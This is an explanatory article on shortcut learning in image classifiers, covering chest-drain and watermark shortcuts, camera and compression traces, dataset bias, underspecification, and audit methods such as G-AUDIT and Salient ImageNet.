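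A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the collection and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set and found a drain in 80%. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected patients who had already been treated, so it hid the network's lower performance on untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones.

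Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared different patients, with and without drains, instead of editing drains out of images, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't directly measure how much the network relied on drains. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax undrained, so the cases without a drain may also have been harder to see. The network probably used the drains, but this difference in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

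Medical care also affects how staff take an image. Patients who are too ill to move get a portable X-ray at the bedside, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to treat the look of a portable scan as evidence of pneumonia. Rulers in photographs of suspicious moles can similarly become shortcuts. These correlations are harder to expose than a hospital's metal token because they follow from common medical practice. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists such by-products of care and site-specific artefacts among the shortcuts that cause failures in medical imaging.

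### Invisible traces of cameras and files

Photographers choose equipment and settings to suit their subject. In LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differ between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens. Websites and editing programs then resize and compress the files. All these steps leave faint patterns in the pixels that people generally can't see. If the pictures in a class were taken and processed in similar ways, these patterns correlate with the class.

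Stojnić and colleagues measured the strength of this correlation with Cramér's V, a statistic for the association between two sets of categories. It starts from a table that counts how many images of each class have each setting. The next step is to compute the counts one would expect if class and setting were unrelated. The statistic $\chi^2$ adds up the squared differences between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Then

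$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $k$ is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. V is 0 when the two are unrelated. When there are at least as many classes as settings, V is 1 if the class completely determines the setting.

For example, a dataset might have 100 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs. If 60 of the cat pictures and 40 of the dog pictures have high-quality compression, each of the four cells in the table differs by 10 from its expected count of 50. This gives $\chi^2 = 4 \times 10^2/50 = 8$ and $V = \sqrt{8/200} = 0.2$.

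Stojnić and colleagues looked at two JPEG settings, the quality level and whether the file stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. The association (V) between these settings and the class was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the standard version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the much larger ImageNet-21k. In the example with cats and dogs, a V of 0.047 would mean a split of about 52 to 48.

Part of each value is due to chance, because V is rarely exactly 0 in a finite dataset with many classes. Without a correction, settings unrelated to class would give a V of roughly 0.03 in ImageNet-1k and 0.04 in ImageNet-21k. Both measured values are higher, and the correlation is still stronger in ImageNet-21k after allowing for chance. Stojnić and colleagues describe both values as low and hard to interpret, and rely only on the comparison between them.

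The networks had four designs, and each was trained on one of the two datasets. The first measure, metadata prediction, is how well a simple classifier can identify an image's processing or camera settings from the network's internal features. The second is how much these settings interfere with recognition. The test classifies each image by comparing it with labelled examples, once when the examples of the correct class share the image's compression and once when the examples of the wrong classes do. The difference in accuracy measures the interference. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k scored higher on both measures.

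ImageNet-21k also has more images and more classes, so this comparison can't establish that the correlation is the cause. The recompression experiment, which tied each class to one of 22 JPEG settings, provides better evidence. Images that did not use their class's setting had a random one, so V roughly equaled the share that did (about 0.8 for a share of 80%). A ResNet-50 trained with no correlation identified the JPEG settings at close to chance. As the correlation grew, metadata prediction improved and interference increased, which fits the eventual loss of accuracy on the original test images.

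Networks trained on the more strongly correlated versions also became better at identifying resizing, camera make and aperture, which the experiment had not tied to the classes. They seem to have become more sensitive to low-level traces in general. When every image used its class's compression setting, the network's features grouped images by compression more clearly than by class.

The natural correlation in ordinary ImageNet also affects networks, but much less than the strongest artificial correlations do. With a ResNet-50 trained on the unmodified images, a classifier picked the right one of six JPEG settings 37% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The interference was 2.7 percentage points.

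Stojnić and colleagues used about 40 million LAION images whose files still contained camera data. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each. In a random subset, the V between topic and camera settings was 0.255. They raised it to 0.396 in the second subset by keeping only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings, and lowered it to 0.166 in the third by evening out the topics.

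Camera settings interfered most with networks trained on the subset with the strongest correlation, and these networks were also the least accurate at recognising what a picture shows (semantic accuracy). Networks trained on the subset with the weakest correlation had the highest semantic accuracy and, in most cases, the least interference. Results for metadata prediction were less conclusive. Selecting images by topic may also have changed the content of the subsets, so this experiment is less well controlled than the recompression of ImageNet, where every version contained the same pictures.

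### Selection by the dataset's makers

The makers of a dataset choose which websites to search, which search terms to use and which results to keep. LAION, for instance, used CLIP to keep images that matched their captions. Such a filter can strengthen a correlation that already exists. If 60% of the cow pictures on the web show grass, and the filter keeps 90% of those but only 50% of the rest, then 73% of the cow pictures in the dataset will show grass.

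In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested the combined effect of such choices with a task they called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on basic visual features of images from 12 well-known datasets, and it identified the source dataset of an image much more often than chance. They attributed this to differences in scenes, photographic style and framing. They also found that models trained on one dataset did poorly on the others.

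Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with modern networks and much larger collections. One version used images from YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC and DataComp (both captioned web images). A network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they split a single dataset at random into several pretend datasets, and networks could not learn to tell those apart.

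They also tried all 20 combinations of three datasets out of six. Accuracy at telling the three apart was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four were the only ones that included both DataComp and LAION, which come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Datasets from the same source are evidently harder to tell apart, which suggests that much of what distinguishes a dataset comes from where its makers got the images.

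It is less clear what the networks recognised, but Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that much of it was image resolution. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves traces. People averaged 45.4% on the three-way test, while a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, which suggests the task doesn't require understanding the scenes. Networks also did well on computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content.

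When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by content without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets hardly better than chance. The datasets could still differ in content, because a grouping method picks up the largest differences between images, such as dogs versus beaches, and can miss smaller differences between datasets. Liu and He found that the features their networks had learned were also useful for recognising objects, so the networks had probably learned something about content as well.

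A collection's signature, whether it lies in the scenes or in the resolution, becomes a spurious feature when different classes come from different collections, as with the COVID-19 X-rays. If all classes share the signature, it cannot help a network separate them.

### Why larger web collections do not remove these correlations

A larger sample removes accidental correlations but not systematic ones. Suppose 80% of all cow pictures on the web show grass. In a random sample of 100 cow pictures, the share showing grass will usually be between 72% and 88%. In a random sample of a million, it will be almost exactly 80%, so the correlation remains.

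Xiao and colleagues tested whether dataset size matters by training networks on a quarter to four times as many images as in their original nine-class dataset. More data improved accuracy, but the accuracy lost to a misleading background hardly changed. Networks trained on all of ImageNet depended less on backgrounds, for reasons Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain. Training on narrower classes reduced the loss in accuracy by only 2.3 points. They suggest that images from other classes might help, so size could matter in ways their experiment did not cover.

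Web collections also introduce their own correlations. For example, Stojnić and colleagues note that pictures of cardboard boxes in LAION often have watermarks. The link between class and compression is stronger in the larger of the two ImageNet versions. For chest X-rays, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise warns that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. New images from another hospital can introduce a shortcut if the disease is more or less common there.

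Replacing photographs with generated images doesn't necessarily help either. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. The generator had probably learned to reproduce the traces of compression and resizing in its own training images, including how those traces correlate with what the images show.

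Xiao and colleagues broke the correlation by training a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Its accuracy became nearly the same whether or not the background matched the object, but it did somewhat worse on ordinary pictures, where the background is a useful clue. The method also requires researchers to know which feature to randomise.

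## Why the features a model relies on are usually unknown

A developer may not know that a shortcut feature is in the data. Even if they do, they may not know that the model uses it, or how strongly.

### The watermark on cardboard boxes

Researchers had used ImageNet for more than a decade before Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, reported a shortcut in its "carton" class. Many of the training images have a Chinese watermark across the centre that names a carton factory or someone to contact there. None of the carton images in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has one. A ResNet-50 recognised 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of images across all 1,000 classes.

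The low score was a clue, but it appeared only because the validation images happened to differ from the training images. If both sets had contained the same watermarks, the network would probably have done well on cartons, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate. Even a score of 48% is weak evidence by itself, since some classes are harder than others.

Li and colleagues therefore ran an intervention test. They laid a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, over the centre of every validation image. The ResNet-50's accuracy across all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Across the 19 models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by an average of 26.7.

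The rise on cartons is the better evidence of a shortcut, because a watermark across the middle of a picture hides part of the box and should not make it easier to recognise. Hiding part of an object could lower accuracy even in a network that had never seen a watermarked carton. The average probability that the ResNet-50 gave to "carton" across all validation images also rose, from 0.07% to about 7.6%. The new watermark had different wording from those in the training images, so the networks were responding to the presence of a watermark rather than to specific wording.

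The models varied widely in how strongly they responded. The gain on cartons ranged from 8 points, for a model trained on billions of Instagram images, to 52 points, for a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures. (The validation set has only 50 cartons, so 8 points is four images.) CLIP models, some of which had trained on LAION, which also contains watermarked cartons, gained 12 to 16 points. Someone who knew that one network used the watermark would still have had to measure every other model separately.

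### Test scores do not identify the feature

Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, and the test score then can't be used to tell which features a model relies on. Suppose a dataset contains images of cows and camels. The animal's appearance matches the label in 95% of the images, and so does the background, independently within each class. An animal might be so blurred that it looks like the other species, or it might be standing in the other species' usual surroundings. A model that uses only the animal scores 95%, and so does a model that uses only the background.

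In 10,000 test images, both cues point to the right label in 9,025 and to the wrong label in 25. They disagree in the remaining 950, and each model is right on 475 of those, so both models score 95%. On images with random backgrounds, the model that relies on the background drops to 50%, while the other still scores 95%.

Mixtures of the two rules are just as hard to tell apart. Suppose a model follows the object in a share $q$ of the disagreements and the background in the rest, regardless of which cue is right. Its test score is 95% for every value of $q$, while its accuracy on random backgrounds is

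$$0.5 + 0.45\,q$$

A model that follows each cue half the time would score 72.5% there. So it is impossible to tell from the test score whether a model relies on the background, or how strongly.

The same test images could be used to tell the models apart if someone had labelled the backgrounds. In 500 of the images the background conflicts with the label, and the object model is right on 475 of those while the background model is right on none. But people rarely label backgrounds unless they already suspect that a model relies on them.

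D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same test score. They contrast this with data on which using a shortcut raises accuracy. Doctors, for example, draw ink marks around moles they consider cancerous. If their judgement rests on information that isn't in the photograph, the most accurate model on the collected images has to use the ink, and any two well-trained models should share that defect. When the procedure is underspecified, a model that ignores the shortcut would score just as well, but nothing in the procedure selects it.

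D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. Their accuracies were almost identical, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but two of these networks gave different labels to 16% of the validation images on average. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

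Researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed for the last stage of training. Performance varied more from network to network on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set.

Different scores on altered images show that the networks had learned different rules, but not which features those rules involve. In an experiment on text, D'Amour and colleagues measured how much models relied on one particular shortcut. They trained language models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, again varying only the seeds. All of the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they relied to different degrees on stereotyped links between gender and occupation. The training data, the network's design and the test score are therefore not enough to determine which shortcuts a particular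 model has learned.

### Learning has preferences

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules rather than complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which networks relied more on a feature that a plain weighted sum could detect than on one that predicted the label better but needed a more complicated calculation. If this carries over to X-rays, a network is more likely to learn a stamp in a fixed corner than the texture of a tumour.

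Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours carried information about the label. Making a shape larger made its colour more available. A ResNet-18 relied on the colour of a large circle more than the best possible classifier would, even when the colour of the smaller square was the better predictor. In similar experiments with lists of numbers instead of images, this excess reliance was greater in networks with more layers.

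They also derived a rule for how the two properties trade off in an idealised two-layer network. Let $a$ be a feature's availability and $\mu$ its predictive strength, measured as the number of standard deviations between each class's average and the midpoint between the classes. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$, so the network is more sensitive to the weaker feature once it is about 1.24 times as available as the stronger one. The derivation depends on several approximations, so we shouldn't expect the exact ratio to hold in a real image classifier.

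To test more realistic images, Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds, a benchmark that combines pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background increasingly predictive. Accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they shrank the background or removed its colour.

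These preferences aren't enough to predict which shortcuts a model will learn. Hermann and colleagues had to test a network before they could conclude that the Waterbirds background was more available than the bird. Their evidence was that the network used the background more than its predictivity justified. Their experiments with size and colour give independent evidence of availability, but only for properties that someone thought to vary. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that when several shortcuts were present, a measure of availability could not detect one that the network learned later than the others. Availability also depends on the network's design, as Geirhos and colleagues showed with stars and moons.

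Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, explain why a network may stop learning once it has a shortcut. Classifiers usually train with a loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score $s$ for that label determines how hard an image pushes the network to change:

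$$\left|\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s}\right| = 1 - p$$

At the start, with two classes, $p$ is about 0.5 and so is the push. Once the network has learned to use the stamp, it may give a stamped cancer image a probability of 0.99, and the push from that image drops to 0.01. The tissue still contains useful evidence, but the image now contributes very little to learning it. The push from images with a misleading stamp stays large, but there are few of them and the network can memorise them.

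The measurements fit this account, though they come from a task with online comments, not images. The gradient from the majority group of comments soon faded to almost nothing, while the gradient from the minority group started high and eventually faded too.

As a remedy, Li, Kumar and Pathak use generative classifiers, which learn what the images with each label look like and then choose the label that makes a new image most probable. Such a model has to account for the whole image, so it can't rely on the stamp alone. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of label and background that a model handles worst) was 32.2% for an ordinary classifier and 79.4% for the generative one.

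However, "avoid" in the paper's title is too strong, because the generative classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images was 96.8%, leaving a gap of 17 points. In simulations, generative classifiers also did worse than ordinary ones when the core feature was noisy. They tend to rely on whichever feature matches the label most consistently, and in a hospital's archive that could well be the stamp.

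### An intervention test needs a candidate

An intervention test changes one named feature and measures the effect on the output. It can show whether a model relies on that feature, which scores and general tendencies cannot. The test needs a control because almost any edit may disturb a network a little, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches as well as side markers. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) recommends a placebo of the same kind as the real edit, such as replacing a background with another of the same type.

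To test whether a model relies on a feature, the tester has to name the feature first, and there are too many possible features to list. On a chest X-ray they include a metal token, a side marker, the make of the scanner, the exposure, the patient's posture, the cropping and the file compression. Datasets seldom label any of these. ImageNet has labels for a thousand kinds of object but none for watermarks. Steinmann and colleagues point out that evaluations with known shortcuts mainly confirm that a model avoids those shortcuts, and do not establish that it uses relevant features. Software can propose more candidates, for example from a model's mistakes, but the test still covers only the features that someone or some program has proposed.

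Alavi proves a guarantee about how often a model will err when features change, but it also applies only to changes that the tested edits can produce. No method that relies only on observing the training data could do better, because two different causal processes can generate exactly the same data but differ in which features will remain reliable.

Even with the right candidates, testing them one at a time can mislead. In Alavi's simplified model, every feature adds its weight to the score for the correct label if it agrees with that label, and subtracts it if it doesn't. The model answers correctly when the total is positive. Suppose the core feature has a weight of 4 and two shortcuts have a weight of 3 each:

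| Misleading features | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | right |
| One shortcut | 4 + 3 − 3 = 4 | right |
| Both shortcuts | 4 − 3 − 3 = −2 | wrong |

Flipping either shortcut alone lowers the model's score from 10 to 4 but doesn't change its answer. A tester who looked only at the answers would conclude that neither shortcut mattered, though the scores would reveal both. Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical, because 20 features with two values each have more than a million combinations.

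The tester must also be able to change the feature without changing anything relevant. *Mask of Truth* describes experiments that covered parts of medical images. Performance under the different masks gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays, but no sign of them for detecting glaucoma in photographs of the eye. Shortcuts are still possible in the glaucoma case, because a network may use the wrong feature within the correct region, and a mask over that region removes the relevant features too.

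### Some features are invisible to people

Looking harder at the images doesn't help when people can't see the relevant pattern. In an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict people's diets from X-rays of their knees. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from a US osteoarthritis research project, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that the labels recorded whether a patient abstained from refried beans or from beer.

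Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that the networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where guessing would give 0.5. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* mentions the study alongside the danger that networks find chance patterns even in random numbers, but Hill and colleagues wrote that their results were not due to "mere chance". Something in the X-rays was correlated with diet in these patients, and the researchers point to differences in equipment and between clinics.

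Those may not be the only reasons. Men drink more beer than women on average and have larger knees, so a network could do better than chance from the size of the bones in a knee X-ray, although Health Imaging calls the task impossible. Either way, a doctor looking at the pictures would not have known what the network was using.

When the researchers tried to remove the influence of variables such as the scanner's manufacturer or the clinic, the networks learned other patterns. Dartmouth Health describes these attempts as only marginally successful. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

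The experiment shows that ordinary medical images contain hidden features and that networks can learn them. Hill and colleagues caution that a network that can learn to recognise the year from an X-ray won't necessarily use the year when it trains to detect arthritis. Someone still has to test whether a particular diagnostic model relies on such features.

There is evidence that models rely on spurious features in photographs too. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that faint traces left by cameras and file processing can help or harm recognition, depending on how they correlate with the pictures' content.

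### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Training a model to ignore one shortcut can change the effect of the others. To study this, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures. Each shows a car in the centre, a city or country background, and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The model must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In the training images, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

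A ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 97.6% accuracy on images with the same mix. Li and colleagues then measured its accuracy separately on images with a misleading background, a misleading object or both. They did the same for networks trained with group DRO, which gives extra weight to the groups of images with the highest loss. Group DRO needs labels for the shortcut, and they supplied them for the background, the object or both. The table shows the drop in percentage points from each network's own average.

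| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, a misleading background lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 15.3 points when the second object is helpful, but by 58 points when that object is already misleading. It is hard to state how strongly a model relies on a feature when the effect depends this much on another cue. Average accuracy barely reflects the larger drop, because both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of images with the training mix.

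With labels for just one shortcut, the network handled that shortcut better and the other one worse. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole and call it amplified reliance. But a larger drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the network gives the other feature more weight. In Alavi's additive model, suppose the car has a weight of 2, the background 3 and the second object 2.5. On an image where only the object is misleading, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the answer is right. If training removes the background's influence, the total becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong. The object's weight hasn't changed, but the background no longer offsets it.

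When both cues are misleading, the total in this example improves from −3.5 to −0.5. The table shows the same pattern, with labels for one shortcut reducing the drop from 69.2 points to about 55 when both cues are misleading. But loss of support can't explain every case. CutMix, a common technique that pastes part of one training image into another, tripled the drop for misleading backgrounds to 45.0 points and raised the drop with both cues misleading to 86.5, so the network probably did come to rely more on the background.

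Methods that infer the shortcut automatically had similar trouble. Several assume that whatever a network learns first is the shortcut. After one pass through the UrbanCars training images, the ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the second object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When one such method, EIIL, inferred the shortcut after one pass, it reduced the accuracy drop from misleading backgrounds to 4.2 points but raised the drop from misleading objects to 24.7. When it inferred the shortcut after two passes, the drops were 21.5 points for backgrounds and 6.8 for objects.

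The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures, which made it depend less on texture. The watermark's effect on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three images. Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut also doesn't always increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers, each on images with a different kind of feature altered, and combines their answers. On UrbanCars, it reduced the drop to 2.1 points for misleading backgrounds, 2.7 for misleading objects and 5.9 for both together. But the developer has to know in advance which kinds of feature to alter.

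### Whether larger models rely less on shortcuts

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models similar to CLIP, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. They measured general accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two benchmarks with known shortcuts, UrbanCars and CelebA. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the shortcut is gender, since few of the men are blond.

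The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. A value of 1 would mean that larger models always did better, and 0 would mean no such tendency. With a different set of text prompts, the correlation on UrbanCars was 0.19, so there may be a weak relationship.

Larger models often have better training data as well, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars it was better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. Size alone seems to have had no dependable effect on robustness. Sarridis and colleagues present the average loss as evidence that scaling reduces robustness, but the results are too erratic to support that. As the models grew, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% in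 one family, and from 52.8% to 79.2% and then to 58.4% in another. The 26 comparisons also overlap, because they come from only 11 sets of models.

General accuracy was a poor guide too. Two models with about 83% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

The amount of training data correlated more consistently with robustness, at 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection. Models trained on one curated set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. They attribute this gap to curation alone, but the two groups also contain different kinds of models. Their figures include a closer comparison between filtered and unfiltered sets of a billion images from the same source. Filtering raised the average from 52.7% to 81.1%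 on CelebA but left it at 62.0% on UrbanCars.

Li and colleagues likewise found that some models with more parameters or more training data lost less accuracy when a watermark was added. Models of one design lost 14.1 points when trained on ImageNet alone and 6.5 points when first trained on a billion Instagram images. The watermark affected all 19 models. Neither CelebA nor UrbanCars tests for watermarks, so testing the models on both would not have revealed this shortcut.

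## Methods that search for unknown shortcuts and what they can miss

Researchers have developed several kinds of methods for finding unknown shortcuts, and two such searches each found hundreds of spurious features in ImageNet. These results are a good reason to think developers may be able to find out which features a model relies on. But every search draws its candidates from a particular source, such as the records kept with the images or a model's mistakes, and it can't find a shortcut that leaves no trace in that source.

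### Ranking the attributes on record

Medical images usually come with some records about the patient and the scan. G-AUDIT, a procedure from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, uses these records to look for potential shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It measures each attribute's utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and its detectability, which is how well a network can work it out from the image (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*). A shortcut needs both, because the classifier has to detect the attribute in the image, without the records, and use it to predict the label.

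Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the timestamp example, half of the images show cancer, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Cancer appears in 90% of the stamped images and 10% of the others, so knowing whether an image is stamped reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The stamp's utility is therefore 0.53. G-AUDIT also adjusts this figure for chance.

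G-AUDIT measures detectability by training a network to predict the attribute from the image, then comparing its predictions with the records on images not used in training. If the attribute is correlated with the disease, a network might predict the attribute just by recognising the disease. When the disease affects how the image looks, G-AUDIT therefore trains one network on images with the disease and another on images without it.

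Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, for the task of separating malignant lesions from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

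The year and the image's dimensions have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the networks must have picked up the original size from traces in the pixels or from something else correlated with it.

A utility of 0.05 is small. If the label and the attribute each had two equally common values, they would match about 63% of the time. To estimate how much damage such a weak association could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an easily detected artificial marker to images, trained classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on images where the marker always pointed to the wrong label. With a marker about as useful as the year, the AUC fell by about 0.2.

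This is a worst case for a model that has learned to use the marker, and it doesn't show that a real skin-cancer classifier relies on the camera. A simple classifier could identify the year almost perfectly from the internal features of a trained skin-cancer network, but a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

Rulers, a suspected shortcut in photographs of moles, are missing from the ranking because the audit did not include them as an attribute. Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would have found the watermarks and chest drains that researchers discovered by hand in X-rays, but it could have done so only if someone had recorded which images contained them. A radiologist had to look for the drains one image at a time. *Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of G-AUDIT, found nearly imperceptible artefacts in medical images, but researchers had inserted them and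 so knew which images had them.

Checking attributes one at a time can also miss shortcuts that combine them. In the toy pictures of stars and moons, each shape appears in two diagonally opposite corners. If all four positions are equally common, knowing whether an object is at the top gives no clue to its shape, and neither does knowing whether it is on the left. Each attribute would have a utility of 0, although the two together determine the label.

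### Asking people about a network's internal features

A search that takes its candidate shortcuts from inside a network doesn't need any records. The second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. The score for a class is a weighted sum of their activations, plus a constant. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people to judge which of these patterns belong to the object. They used a robust network, one trained on images with small changes designed to fool it, because the units of such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.

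For each class, "Salient ImageNet" selected the five units with the largest product of average activation and weight in the class score. Crowdsourced workers saw the five images that activated each unit most strongly, along with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to activate the unit even more. Five workers judged whether each unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 of the 1,160 units examined across 232 classes, most of the workers judged that the unit responded to something other than the main object. One of these units, for the class "band aid", responded to fingers.

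*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found at least one spurious feature in 357 of them. In 15 classes, all five features that workers inspected were spurious.

Singla and Feizi also tested whether ordinary networks use these features by adding noise to the regions where the units respond. For the class "drake", noise on any spurious feature reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, compared with less than 5% for any core feature.

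In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) set a stricter test by looking for features that make a network name a class even when the object is absent. They used principal component analysis to find combinations of units, rather than single units, along which the training images of a class differ most. For each of the top 128 combinations, they altered a plain grey image to activate the combination as strongly as possible. They kept the ten combinations whose altered images the network assigned most confidently to the class.

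A researcher then spent about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, looking at these images alongside training photographs and heatmaps. After a second person checked the results, the list contained 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

One such shortcut is the bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images. Neuhaus and colleagues collected web photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them, and four different ImageNet networks labelled these "hummingbird". The networks gave the same label to photographs of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Since no hummingbird was present, these labels are strong evidence that the networks rely on the feeder.

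Singla and Feizi's earlier search missed some of the features that Neuhaus and colleagues found, even though both groups searched ImageNet using robust ResNet-50s. Singla and Feizi had inspected only five units per class. Neuhaus and colleagues could also miss features, because they kept only those that could trigger a class almost on their own. A feature that changes the prediction only when two classes have similar scores could be excluded even if it had a large effect on accuracy.

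Both searches also depend on a person recognising the pattern. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may not work for signals without a location in the image, such as a person's gender. The traces left by cameras and file compression also lack a location, and they are nearly invisible. Each group also searched only one robust network. Most of the features that Neuhaus and colleagues found also affected other networks, but their search would have missed a shortcut that only ordinary networks use.

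### Looking for patterns in a model's mistakes

In slice discovery, software groups similar test images and looks for groups on which a model does badly. The software then describes each group using captions or a model such as CLIP, for example as "waterbirds in a forest". The radiologist who noticed that a network kept missing collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains did the same thing by hand.

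A model's mistakes reveal a shortcut only if the test images include cases where the shortcut leads to a wrong prediction, as Choi and Lim (2025) point out in *ConceptScope*. For the same reason, Singla and Feizi decided against choosing units by their association with errors.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that even when a group stands out, it shows only which images the model fails on, not which feature is responsible. Their method maps where in the image a shortcut lies by comparing heatmaps from three networks: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a suspected attribute such as the patient's sex. It then groups images with similar patterns, much as an older method called SpRAy clusters heatmaps.

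On chest X-rays, the evidence for the shortcut was concentrated around the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs. Inspecting the images the method ranked riskiest uncovered errors faster than inspecting images at random. However, the auditor has to name the suspected attribute first, and Achara and colleagues had deliberately introduced the correlations into the training data.

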